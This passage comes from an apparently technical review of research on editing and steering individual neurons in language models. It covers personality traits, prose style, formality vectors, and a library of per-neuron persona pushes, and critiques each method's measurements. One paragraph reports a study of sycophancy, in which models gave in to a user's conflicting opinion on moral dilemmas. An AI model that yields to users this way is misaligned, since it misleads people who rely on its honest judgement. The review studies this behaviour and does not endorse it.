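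Some of the lost points may also come from refusals rather than inability. Wei and colleagues report that a model steered towards low openness sometimes refuses to engage, as a closed-minded person might. A maths test would mark such a refusal wrong even if the model could have solved the problem.

The other evidence for shared neurons is a plot of activations in which replies for the two poles form distinct but partly overlapping clusters. Zheng and colleagues write that neurons in the overlapping areas serve several functions. But each point in the plot represents a sample of text, not a neuron, so the overlap cannot show which neurons have more than one function.

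A set of 42,000 neurons, or 9 per cent of the model's total, very likely includes some that affect arithmetic. To test whether personality neurons in particular affect it, researchers could rank neurons by their effect on maths answers and count how many of the top-ranked ones are also personality neurons. They could also edit the same number of random neurons by similar amounts and compare the effect on maths answers. Neither study reports either test.

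### Disagreeable replies

The published tables add the scores for the two poles together, and each pole can contribute at most 5 points. NPTI's total of 9.64 therefore means that the low pole contributed at least 4.64, so its disagreeable replies had an average agreeableness rating of at most 1.36 on the scale from 1 to 5. The same conclusion doesn't follow for DPN-LE at a strength of 0.8, because its total of 7.76 could come from many combinations of scores.

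In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the model responds to a conflict at work. Unedited, it answers professionally and acknowledges both sides. With the high-pole edit, it proposes mediation. With the low-pole edit, it opens with "Ugh, really?", dismisses the conflict as drama and suggests telling the people involved to deal with it. The aggression test might not have detected this kind of impatience and rudeness.

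Other replies are milder. Deng and colleagues made a model both closed and disagreeable and asked how it would join a debate about a cultural trend. It replied that it usually avoids heated debates and generally prefers tradition. The version with a simple prompt was far more combative and said it would refuse to budge. A low agreeableness score can reflect selfishness, distrust or immodesty as well as quarrelsomeness, so even this trait is broader than truculence. Separate ratings for the cooperation facet would measure truculence more closely.

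Wei and colleagues also found that the neurons selected for one trait differed between topics about as much as the neurons for different traits differed from each other. When they retested NPTI on new questions spread evenly over 30 topics, its agreeableness score fell from 9.64 to 8.82. But they also lowered the strength from 1.4 to 1.1 for this test, so the new questions may not be the cause. The one-adjective prompt, which has no strength to adjust, scored 9.66, almost the same as before.

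### A stable disposition or a way of talking

PersonalityBench asks what the model feels or would do in an imaginary situation, so the replies are self-descriptions in prose. It does not measure whether the model acts disagreeably in many situations, including ones with no obvious connection to personality, as a disagreeable person would. The descriptions used to find the neurons and the instructions to the judge draw on the same lists of facets. An edit that made the model talk like the description of a disagreeable person could therefore get a high score without changing anything else.

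In the NPTI study, people also ranked the replies and broadly confirmed the automatic scores, so the judge is probably not the main problem. The human rankings matter because agreement between two judge models does not show that people would agree with them, as *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) warns. The ratings are good evidence that the edited replies express the trait, but they do not show whether the model would also act on it.

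The first version of the NPTI paper, by Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), includes a test that the published version leaves out. It used a person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire to set the edit, then measured how far the model's answers to the IPIP-NEO-300 differed from that person's. On agreeableness, the average error was 0.78 on a five-point scale. DPN-LE, which did not use the shorter questionnaire, had an error of 1.58. If people chose all five options equally often, answering at random would give an average error of 1.6, and always choosing the middle option would give 1.2. DPN-LE can thus make a model sound disagreeable without reproducing any particular person's answers.

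Language models also answer questionnaires less consistently than people do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews tests in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, or returned nearly opposite profiles when the wording changed. *CAPE* (2025) found that reordering the questions shifted Llama-3.1-8B's profile. For such reasons, *FATE-5* (2026) uses different questionnaires for training and evaluation, and adds a test in dialogue.

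Even a consistent questionnaire score may not predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave 11 models a Big Five questionnaire. When the models played a persona, their answers to items about the same trait agreed with each other as well as people's do. But the correlation between the scores and the models' behaviour was only about 0.06 to 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Random error in the questionnaire can't explain this weak correlation, since the scores were reliable.

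In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to name the trait that matched each statement from a questionnaire. They then set 30 per cent of the model's neurons, those most selective for one trait, to extreme values. For some traits, the trait that a probe read from the model's activations changed to the intended one more than 80 per cent of the time, but the model's written answer did so at most about half the time. When they aimed for agreeableness, the model often answered "extraversion" instead. The experiment tested how the model names traits rather than whether it has them, but it shows that a large internal change can have a modest effect on the output.

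*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode Big Five steering vectors. DPN-LE works in much the same way as a steering vector, so a user might also undo an edit that makes the model disagreeable by asking it to be kind, though neither neuron study tests this.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on sycophancy. The researchers gave 12 models a questionnaire and behavioural tasks. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction psychologists expect in people, about what chance would produce. In the sycophancy task, a model first answered a moral dilemma alone, then saw it again with a conflicting opinion from the user. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly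 raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user. The researchers changed the prompt rather than the neurons, so editing neurons might have a different effect.

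## Neurons linked to prose style

Neuron edits have had only small effects on prose style. The main study, *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024), switched off neurons in LLaMA-3-8B that respond to one style so that the model would rewrite text in another. The success rate rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points across twelve kinds of rewriting, and part of that gain came from a change to how the model picks its words. The one neuron-level study of literary prose has serious measurement problems. Steering whole layers has given smoother control of formality.

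### Finding and switching off style neurons

Text style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. Unedited LLaMA-3 often copies the text instead. It returned 34 per cent of polite sentences unchanged when asked to make them impolite.

Lai and colleagues' method, sNeuron-TST, has three stages. First, they run texts in both styles through the model and list the k neurons with the highest positive activations for each style. They tune k between 500 and 10,000, at most about 2 per cent of the model's neurons. Second, they remove every neuron that is on both lists. If the formal list is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the informal list is {3, 4, 5, 6}, neurons 1 and 2 count as formal and neurons 5 and 6 as informal. Third, they set the neurons for the original text's style to zero while the model writes.

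The second stage exists because the lists can be very similar. When Lai and colleagues tried the entropy score that Tang and colleagues had used for languages, nearly 95 per cent of the neurons it identified for Democratic and Republican text were the same.

Comparing lists is a crude way to find a difference. A neuron that ranks just inside the cutoff for formal text and just outside it for informal text counts as formal, even if it is almost equally active on both. The comparison also drops a neuron that is twice as active on formal text if it ranks high on both lists. NPTI, the personality method, avoids both problems by selecting neurons by the size of the difference in activation between the two poles.

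To check that the neurons matter, the researchers also switched off the ones for the target style. The comparison is fair because the two sets are always the same size. The percentages below are the share of rewrites that a classifier assigned to the target style. The figures in brackets are perplexity, where lower values mean more fluent text.

| Rewrite | Unedited | Source-style neurons off | Target-style neurons off |
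|---|---|---|---|
| Informal → formal | 80.0% (93) | 80.5% (104) | 76.3% (113) |
| Formal → informal | 11.2% (88) | 13.6% (97) | 8.5% (106) |
| Impolite → polite | 79.5% (105) | 80.1% (127) | 65.5% (136) |
| Polite → impolite | 14.8% (92) | 19.4% (105) | 9.3% (113) |

Both edits always worked in the expected direction, unlike the edits to Qwen's aggression neurons. But switching off the neurons for the target style hurt more than switching off those for the source style helped. The neurons seem to help the model write in a style, but removing one style does little to produce its opposite.

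### Contrastive decoding

Fluency, measured by GPT-2's perplexity on the finished text, got worse whichever neurons the researchers switched off. A perplexity of 100 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. According to Lai and colleagues, the edit makes words in the remaining style more likely even where they don't fit, so the model tends to string such words together.

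Their remedy is contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions at two depths. They convert the residual stream at an earlier layer into next-word probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. Each candidate word then gets the score

score = log(p_final / p_earlier)

The earlier layer is one of the last few, chosen afresh for each word as the one whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Only words with a high enough final probability can compete. (The printed formula admits only the single most likely word, which would make the comparison pointless, so it has presumably lost a factor.)

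One test sentence, "It's hot, open the window", shows how the stages fit together. The researchers switch off the impolite neurons and ask the model for a polite version with the same meaning. To use invented numbers, suppose the final layer gives "It's" a 50 per cent probability of being the first word and "Do" 30 per cent, while the earlier layer gives them 50 and 10 per cent. Dividing the final layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's gives ratios of 1 and 3, so if these were the only two options, "Do" would have a probability of 75 per cent and "It's" 25 per cent. In the actual test, the unedited model wrote "It's hot, please open the window", and the edited one wrote "Do you mind if I open the window?" The second reply is more polite, but it leaves out the heat and has the speaker open the window instead of the listener.

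Lai and colleagues write that contrastive decoding helps fluency because its comparison between layers keeps ordinary function words and restrains style words that don't fit. But the formula favours words whose probability rises in the last layers, and they say those are mostly words in the target style. Consistent with this, adding contrastive decoding to the neuron edit raised success at turning Shakespeare into modern English from 68.4 to 73.4 per cent. Fluency also improved, though the reason is unclear. Perplexity fell from 104 to 91 for informal-to-formal rewrites and from 127 to 105 for impolite-to-polite ones.

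### Results for six pairs of styles

The full method gave these results, with the unedited model's score first in each cell. Meaning is the similarity between numerical representations of the original and the rewrite, with a maximum score of 100.

| Rewrite | Style (%) | Meaning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal → formal | 80.0 → 80.8 | 86.0 → 85.8 | 93 → 91 |
| Formal → informal | 11.2 → 14.4 | 74.7 → 86.3 | 88 → 81 |
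| Toxic → neutral | 47.7 → 55.4 | 73.5 → 75.9 | 114 → 86 |
| Neutral → toxic | 29.0 → 32.0 | 82.7 → 80.1 | 191 → 172 |
| Democratic → Republican | 35.5 → 37.8 | 82.5 → 82.3 | 88 → 85 |
| Republican → Democratic | 48.2 → 50.3 | 75.8 → 75.0 | 68 → 67 |
| Impolite → polite | 79.5 → 80.6 | 75.3 → 75.7 | 105 → 105 |
| Polite → impolite | 14.8 → 23.3 | 89.1 → 82.5 | 92 → 83 |
| Shakespeare → modern | 63.8 → 73.4 | 78.8 → 77.2 | 198 → 152 |
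| Modern → Shakespeare | 43.8 → 45.1 | 62.3 → 60.9 | 136 → 135 |
| Positive → negative | 76.4 → 77.9 | 76.2 → 75.3 | 177 → 174 |
| Negative → positive | 52.8 → 54.7 | 74.5 → 74.2 | 126 → 110 |

Style improved in every row, but only three rows improved by more than four points. With 500 to 2,000 test sentences per task, most of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The gain for informal to formal, for example, is four sentences out of 500. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 showed a similar pattern, and polite to impolite and Shakespeare to modern were again among its largest gains.

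The edited model still made only 14 per cent of formal sentences informal and 23 per cent of polite ones impolite. Lai and colleagues attribute its weaker performance in these directions than in the reverse to training text that is mostly polite and formal, and to the model's tendency to give safe replies.

The meaning scores are less favorable with LaBSE, the embedding model the researchers name as their main measure. The figures above match those their appendix attributes to a different model. With LaBSE, similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.54 for modern to Shakespeare and from 0.76 to 0.64 for negative to positive, and the large improvement for formal to informal disappeared.

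### Keeping the shared neurons

When the researchers kept the shared neurons in the set they switched off, the edit did slightly more harm than good. Averaged over the twelve directions, style accuracy was:

| Version | Average style accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 48.6% |
| Neurons off, shared ones included | 47.5% |
| Neurons off, shared ones excluded | 50.1% |
| The same, with contrastive decoding | 52.1% |

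In the Shakespeare-to-modern direction, including the shared neurons cut accuracy from 63.8 to 55.8 per cent, while excluding them gave 63.0 per cent. Including them worked better only in the Democratic-to-Republican direction.

This makes sense if the shared neurons do general work needed for writing in either style. However, the scores with shared neurons included are identical to those for Tang and colleagues' entropy method, which also ranks neurons differently, so the comparison changes two things at once. Removing the shared neurons from the same ranked lists, and changing nothing else, would isolate their effect.

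### Neurons and literary prose

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons behind good prose in GPT-2 Medium, a small early model. The study compared activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on a GPT-4 imitation, and ranked neurons by Cohen's d, the measure that DPN-LE also uses. Several of the top neurons responded to short words such as "said" and "took", and others to the boundaries between clauses.

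Ablating the top neuron in layer 21 lowered a literary style score by 13 per cent, and ablating five lowered it by 8 per cent. But ablating ten raised it by 11 per cent, and ablating 50 raised it by 26 per cent. Amplifying the top 20 neurons in each late layer by a factor of 2.5 also made the text more "literary", shortening the average word from 5.2 to 4.6 letters and lengthening the average sentence from 18 to 22 words.

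Enkhbayar suggests that some of these neurons detect literary text and steer the model away from it. The score is a more likely explanation. It combines the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so a rambling sentence of short words can score higher than a well-made one. In the printed sample, the unedited model continues the story's opening with a sentence very close to Melville's own. The amplified model writes of "a queer set of men" instead, and such changes count as progress towards Melville under these measures.

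The study's figures also conflict. The largest Cohen's d is 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. A 14,000-word story, split as the study describes, should give about 50 passages rather than 156. The results are therefore weak evidence about literary neurons, though they show how easily a style score can mislead.

### A dial for formality and complexity

In *CAUSAL-STEER*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) wanted to let users adjust a model's style gradually. Their method edits the combined output of the MLP in several layers, not individual neurons. It also tries to keep differences in topic from affecting the comparison between styles. This is usually done with a parallel corpus, which contains each text in both styles but is expensive to make.

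Causal-Steer gets round this by changing the model while keeping the text the same. The researchers train a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, on formal text, and another on informal text. They then run each text through the model with and without the adapter and subtract:

Δv = f(model with adapter, text) − f(model, text)

Here f is the MLP's output at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Because the text is the same in both runs, most of the topic cancels out. The researchers reverse the sign of the informal differences so that all of them point towards formality. They keep only the eight directions in which the differences vary most, then take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Like an ordinary median, it is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. The result, v, is the style vector, and during writing they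 change the MLP's output z to

z′ = z + α × v / ‖v‖

where α is the setting of the dial. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they do this in layers 18 to 23. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 to 10:

| Setting | Difficulty or formality | Relevance | Fluency | Accuracy or tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 8.42 | 9.75 | 8.35 | 8.59 |
| Simple | 2.77 | 9.29 | 8.41 | 6.85 |
| Formal | 8.61 | 9.84 | 8.66 | 9.55 |
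| Informal | 2.22 | 9.38 | 7.73 | 5.74 |

Simple answers were less accurate, and the drop was much larger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where accuracy fell to 4.06. Causal-Steer's complex answers scored only slightly higher for complexity in Qwen than those from a plain steering vector made by averaging differences (8.42 against 8.00), but three human judges preferred Causal-Steer's complex answers in 65 per cent of comparisons among three methods. The subtraction step added about half a point of difficulty, and averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one added about four.

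The best evidence that the method works without parallel texts comes from a version trained only on simple answers. When steered in the opposite direction, it produced complex answers with a difficulty rating of 8.40, almost the same as the full method's. The formality test is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues derived the formality vector from 16,000 parallel sentence pairs.

An on/off edit gives only two points of comparison, so it can't show whether half the edit would have half the effect. With a method of adjustable strength, researchers can see how the style changes between the extremes and where quality starts to fall. In Causal-Steer, ratings of formality and difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the strength setting, α, and fluency and relevance stayed high except at extreme settings. Adjustable strength also lets users choose a moderate level. Neuron edits can vary in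 strength too, as DPN-LE's do, but Lai and colleagues report only full ablation.

Turning up the complexity setting also made answers more formal, and turning up the formality setting made them more complex. The informal setting can make answers childish as well as informal. In a German test, the model answered a question about financial crises in baby talk, mentioning sandcastles and kindergarten friends.

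### What counts as style

Wang and colleagues show four answers to the question of why two-legged robots stand with bent knees. The most informal uses the word "comfy" and the most formal uses "musculature", but all four open by announcing several reasons, continue with a numbered list under bold headings, and close with a summary. Steering changed the vocabulary of the answers but not their structure, and a formality rating would not reveal this.

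Most tests share a weakness in how they define style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that style-transfer studies define the target as a class, such as polite, formal or non-toxic. Classes are convenient because a classifier can score them, and *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) finds that such scores agree moderately to well with people's judgements. But *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that a system can easily inflate its style score by returning random sentences in the target style.

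A meaning score should detect that trick, but many give higher marks to text that copies the original. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) found that a common measure of word overlap correlated at −0.82 with people's ratings of sentiment rewrites. Such rewrites also change the content. For example, Lai and colleagues' model turned a complaint about a dry slice with a weird taste into "The slice was moist and taste good".

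Rhythm, imagery and sentence structure are harder to study because they are hard to vary alone. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) asked a language model to rewrite texts while changing one aspect of style, and a judge model rated how much each aspect changed. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5 per cent of rewrites for vocabulary and 87 per cent for syntax, but in only 50.5 per cent for figurative language and 25.5 per cent for structure. A search for "structure neurons" that used such rewrites as contrast pairs would therefore mostly find neurons for something else.

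The style of an individual author is even harder to imitate. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tested six methods of imitating a scientist's style from three abstracts. With all six, a closer match to the scientist's style came with lower-quality text.

Recent work on literary technique has mostly used SAE features instead of neurons. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) describe one feature in Llama and one in Gemma for "show, don't tell", the advice to convey emotion through physical detail without naming it. They also found a feature for making familiar things seem strange, but none for free indirect discourse, in which the narration takes on a character's voice. Their evidence for the "show, don't tell" features is a handful of passages. The Gemma passage fits the description,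 with its clinking silverware and hissing steamer, but the Llama passage still tells the reader the emotion, with a "melancholy veil" and hearts that weigh heavy.

*LITERARYBIGFIVE* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) steers Llama-2 along five axes, including ornateness and classicism, to restore an author's style to neutral versions of passages from well-known books. At low ornateness the model wrote "She is friendly and gracious", and at high ornateness "She is all affability and condescension". The second phrase is Jane Austen's own, from *Pride and Prejudice*, one of the test books, so the model may have recalled the novel rather than made a plain sentence ornate. A test on unpublished prose would show which it was doing.

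## Pushing every neuron of one model, one at a time

In the experiments so far, researchers chose neurons that seemed important and then edited those. For the *Neuron Persona Library* (October 2026), Joshua Fonseca Rivera instead pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9 per cent) described the model as someone or something other than an AI.

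These pushes were far larger than a neuron's ordinary activity. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of how large such a push can be before the text becomes incoherent.

### The replies

Without a push, the model introduces itself as Qwen, a large language model from Alibaba Cloud. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it says "I am a smallpox virus." The judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories:

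| Kind of reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (someone or something other than an AI) | 34,220 | 3.9% |
| Off topic | 35,074 | 4.0% |
| Changed assistant, rated 6 or higher for weirdness | 8,827 | 1.0% |
| All others | 806,615 | 91.2% |

The last row presumably combines ordinary replies, milder changes and pushes that never gave a coherent reply. The shares are percentages of pushes, and each neuron had two, one in each direction. Persona neurons therefore make up between 3.9 per cent of neurons, if they all produced a persona in both directions, and 7.7 per cent, if they all did so in only one.

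Whenever a reply was incoherent, Fonseca Rivera retried the push at a lower strength than the initial 1.25. The whole run took 1,891,603 replies, about a million of which were retries. Each push could be retried at most three times, so at least 38 per cent of pushes gave an incoherent reply at 1.25.

The 3.9 per cent is the share of pushes that gave a persona at the strongest setting that produced a coherent reply. If a neuron's first reply was coherent and normal, the search stopped there, even if a weaker push would have produced a persona. Similarly, a neuron that gave a persona at 0.5 but a coherent, off-topic reply at 1.25 counts as off topic. The share of pushes that could give a persona at some setting may therefore be higher.

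The judge's errors matter more than usual here because personas are rare. Haiku labeled about 850,000 replies as something other than a persona. If it mistook one in 200 non-personas for a persona, about 4,250 of the reported personas would be false, or an eighth of the total. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen personas would give an estimate of how many are wrong, but nobody has done so.

The site also warns that a neuron may act differently on other prompts. Answers to "Who are you?" are self-descriptions, which proved unreliable as evidence of personality traits. The prompt contains no false claim to correct or opinion to dispute, so the library can't show which neurons would make Qwen more sycophantic or more truculent.

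### How large the push is

The library pushes a neuron by adding c × w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output vector and c = ± α × r / ‖w‖. Here α is the strength of the push and r is the typical length of the stream. If r is 100 and w has a length of 0.5, a strength of 1 gives c = ± 100 / 0.5 = ± 200. The push then has a length of 200 × 0.5 = 100, the same as the typical length of the stream.

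If the neuron's activation on some token is 2, its contribution has a length of 1. Doubling the activation adds another 1, which is a hundredth of the library's push. Matching that push would require multiplying the activation by 101, or by 2,001 on a token where the activation is 0.1.

Dividing by ‖w‖ gives every neuron in a layer a push of the same length. This makes the neurons easy to compare as directions, but it ignores how active they normally are. A neuron with a long output vector and frequent high activations gets a push no larger than one that hardly ever contributes.

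A push can also have the opposite of a neuron's usual effect, because "up" in the library always means adding the output vector. Pushing up the OLMo neuron that usually suppresses the word "again" would promote the word everywhere.

Shone and Dunlap see a neuron as a context-gated steering vector, and the library's push keeps the vector but removes the gate. That is a reasonable way to look for useful steering directions, and they report that neuron output vectors steer about as well as trained methods. But the smallpox reply doesn't mean that neuron 271 is normally active on text about smallpox. A reader would have to look at the passages that activate it to find out.

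### From dose to alignment

Liu builds on perturbation probing, the method behind the experiments on false claims, and uses the same kind of push as the library. The dose t is the number of output vectors added to the stream. The coherence budget B is the dose at which the push becomes as long as the stream:

B = ‖r‖ / ‖w‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the residual stream at the neuron's layer. In the example above, B is 100 / 0.5 = 200. The strength of the push is the dose divided by the budget, s = t / B. This is the quantity the library calls α, but the two measure the stream's length on different text, so their values differ slightly. The neuron's natural activation of 2 is a strength of 0.01.

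This ratio matters because normalization passes each block of the model the stream's direction but not its size. The effect of a push therefore depends on how far it turns the stream towards the neuron's output vector. Liu measures this by the alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the stream and the output vector. An alignment of 0 means that they are at right angles, and 1 means that they point the same way.

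For a push at right angles to the stream, the alignment follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let the stream have length R. A push of strength s has length sR, and the two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The new stream is the long side, with length

√(R² + s²R²) = R√(1 + s²)

The part of it that lies along the output vector is the push itself, sR. The cosine is the ratio of the two:

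alignment = sR / (R√(1 + s²)) = s / √(1 + s²)

This is the same as Liu's curve, which uses g for the strength. Measured alignments in six models agreed with it to two decimal places at every dose. Any push at right angles must obey the formula, so the agreement confirms only that the software added the vector as intended and that output vectors usually start out nearly at right angles to the stream. Such angles are expected in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016.

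For the same example neuron, the library's four strengths give these values:

| Change | Output vectors added | Length of push | Length of new stream | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling an activation of 2 | 2 | 1 | 100.0 | 0.01 |
| Strength 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 111.8 | 0.45 |
| Strength 0.75 | 150 | 75 | 125.0 | 0.60 |
| Strength 1 | 200 | 100 | 141.4 | 0.71 |
| Strength 1.25 | 250 | 125 | 160.1 | 0.78 |

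The curve is almost a straight line for small pushes and then flattens. Increasing the push from 0 to 0.5 raises the alignment by 0.45, while increasing it from 1 to 2 raises the alignment only from 0.71 to 0.89. Liu calls this saturation. The extra length does some harm, because the vectors that later layers add to the stream have less effect when its length is 160 than when it is 100.

A few neurons already have a noticeable alignment before any push. Liu found two with small budgets that started at 0.24 and 0.36. The formula for such neurons is (k + s) / √(1 + 2ks + s²), where k is the starting alignment. With k = 0.36, a push of strength 0.5 gives an alignment of 0.68, compared with 0.45 for a neuron that starts at zero, so the same nominal strength is a much stronger intervention.

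### The trigger and the ceiling

According to Liu, a single neuron can coherently control a behaviour only if the behaviour changes at a lower alignment than the one at which the output collapses into repetition or scrambled text. Liu calls the first alignment the trigger, the second the ceiling, and the rule the control-window law.

The clearest example is neuron 13,312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Liu gave the model simple sums in the form "a+b=" and pushed the neuron by increasing amounts. At small doses the model added the numbers. From an alignment of about 0.3 it multiplied them instead, so that 3+4 would give 12. The answers began to break down at about 0.75, and the ceiling is near 0.84. Solving the formula for s turns an alignment k back into a strength:

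s = k / √(1 − k²)

The switch to multiplication therefore needs a push about 0.31 times as long as the stream, and the ceiling is about 1.55 times as long. This test needs no judge model because each answer is the sum, the product or neither.

The trigger varies by behaviour. Language choice also switches at about 0.3, but one neuron in Qwen3.5-2B makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible" only from about 0.6, which takes a push of strength 0.75. The trigger also depends on how many tokens of the reply the experimenter reads, since some changes appear only after several tokens.

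The language result contrasts with an earlier one from perturbation probing, in which Liu and colleagues ablated 200 "language" neurons in Qwen3-4B and got no Chinese answers to English prompts. When Liu pushed a single neuron in that model, number 347 in layer 25, the model switched language on all 12 test prompts. Ablation tests whether the model needs a neuron for its current behaviour, while a push tests what happens when the neuron's output vector makes up a large part of the residual stream, which may never happen in normal use.

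To find the ceiling, Liu picked 24 random neurons per model and raised the dose on each until the text collapsed into repetition, meaning that fewer than 30% of adjacent word pairs were distinct. The table gives the average collapse dose as a multiple of the budget, the ceiling calculated from the formula, and the share of the variation between neurons that the budget explains.

| Model | Collapse dose ÷ budget | Ceiling | Variation explained |
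|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 97% |

Seven of the eight models collapse when the push is roughly one and a half times as long as the residual stream. Gemma-3 collapses when the push is less than a third of the stream's length. Liu attributes this to a single dimension holding nearly all of the length of Gemma's stream. Suppose one entry is 100 and all the others together have a length of 10. A push of 31 is less than a third of the whole vector's length but about three times the length of the other entries combined, where most of the model's information would have to be. In less extreme cases, how concentrated the stream is predicts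 little about how large a push a model tolerates. Phi-3.5's stream is also fairly concentrated, yet that model tolerates about as much as the Qwen models.

In Qwen and Llama, raising a neuron's activation has the same effect as adding its output vector to the stream. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, however, rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so raising one activation mostly shrinks the contributions of the other neurons in the layer. Liu found that a single neuron could not raise the alignment above 0.19 this way, however high its activation. Pushing Gemma's stream directly along the same vector could exceed that limit, but the neuron itself can't produce that change.

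### How much the law predicts

As Liu acknowledges, the control-window law is close to a definition. If coherent control means that the behaviour changes while the text remains coherent, the change has to come before the collapse. The theory is useful only if an experimenter can predict both the trigger and the ceiling. The ceiling can be partly predicted from the budget, which requires only the model's weights and one run on ordinary text. The budget explains between a quarter and nearly all of the variation in collapse dose, depending on the model, but the multiple of about 1.5 still has to come from a test on each model family. The trigger has to be found by experiment because it can't be determined from the weights.

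Liu studied choices between clearly different outputs, such as adding or multiplying, and did not measure triggers for sycophancy, hostility or prose style. A tone that changes by degrees may not flip at any single point. For example, replies became steadily more agreeable as the strength of DPN-LE's edits increased.

A trigger can also be much lower than 0.3 when two answers are almost tied. Switching off one neuron in Qwen3.5-2B changed its answer on one of 16 false claims, though this presumably moved the stream very little. The triggers in *Leverage Is Not Reach* are for turning a model away from an answer it strongly favours. For the example neuron, with a budget of 200 and an activation of 2, reaching an alignment of 0.3 would take roughly thirty times its normal activation, which is one reason doubling a single neuron's activation so rarely has a visible effect.

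It is better to report doses as a share of each neuron's budget. If two neurons have budgets of 20 and 200, setting both activations to 40 gives strengths of 2 and 0.2. The first edit will probably wreck the text and the second will probably do nothing, so an experimenter who tried only this value could wrongly conclude that neither neuron controls anything.

The library already scales its pushes this way, and its starting strength of 1.25 is just below the average collapse point of all four Qwen models that Liu tested, but at least 38 per cent of its pushes were incoherent at that strength. Qwen3-8B wasn't one of the four, and individual neurons vary around the average. The coherence tests also differ. Liu's test measures repetition, so varied nonsense would pass, while Haiku would probably mark it as incoherent.

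The library is designed to find the largest push to each neuron that keeps the text coherent, which is roughly the neuron's upper limit. It doesn't record the lowest strength at which a persona appears. A persona found at strength 1.25 might already appear at 0.3, which would leave a wide range for control, or it might appear only just before the text becomes incoherent. Rerunning the 34,220 personas at lower strengths would distinguish these cases. It would be just as useful to try pushes of the same length in random directions, to see how many personas depend on the choice of neuron and how many come from any strong disturbance to the model.

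### Why the batch matters

The library uses greedy decoding, so the same push should give the same reply every time. But the hardware processes prompts together in batches to save time, and about a third of replies under strong pushes changed when only the batch changed.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces such changes to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total, and the software chooses an order that suits the shape of the batch. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. The resulting differences in the logits are usually tiny, but they can swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the reply then continues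 from a different word.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy replies across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The replies diverged much less with 32-bit numbers than with BF16, which rounds more coarsely.

Qwen3-8B's reply to a prompt can depend on the batch even without a push. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same reply alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts, but in a batch of eight copies the reply differed from the 58th token on. One prompt isn't enough to tell how common this is, but judging by the library's figure of a third, strong pushes seem to make it much worse. When the unpushed model answers "Who are you?", the best token is far more likely than the next. A push that leaves dozens of nouns almost equally likely after "I am a" would make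 the choice depend on rounding.

Fonseca Rivera reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, and 536 of them (92 per cent) reproduced. Replies in general changed much more often, which is compatible with this result because a reply can change its wording and keep its persona. Clear personas are also likely to be the most stable, so the 92 per cent shouldn't be extended to all 34,220. Some neurons with a normal reply would presumably have produced a persona in another layout. Errors in the two directions may partly cancel in the total, but the entry for any one neuron is less certain than it looks.

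### The Talkie version

In *Talkie Persona Library*, Breen applied the same formula and the same four strengths to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as a "vintage" language model, trained only on text from before 1931. Pushing neurons led Talkie to call itself, among other things, a water-hen, a departed spirit and Rebellion personified.

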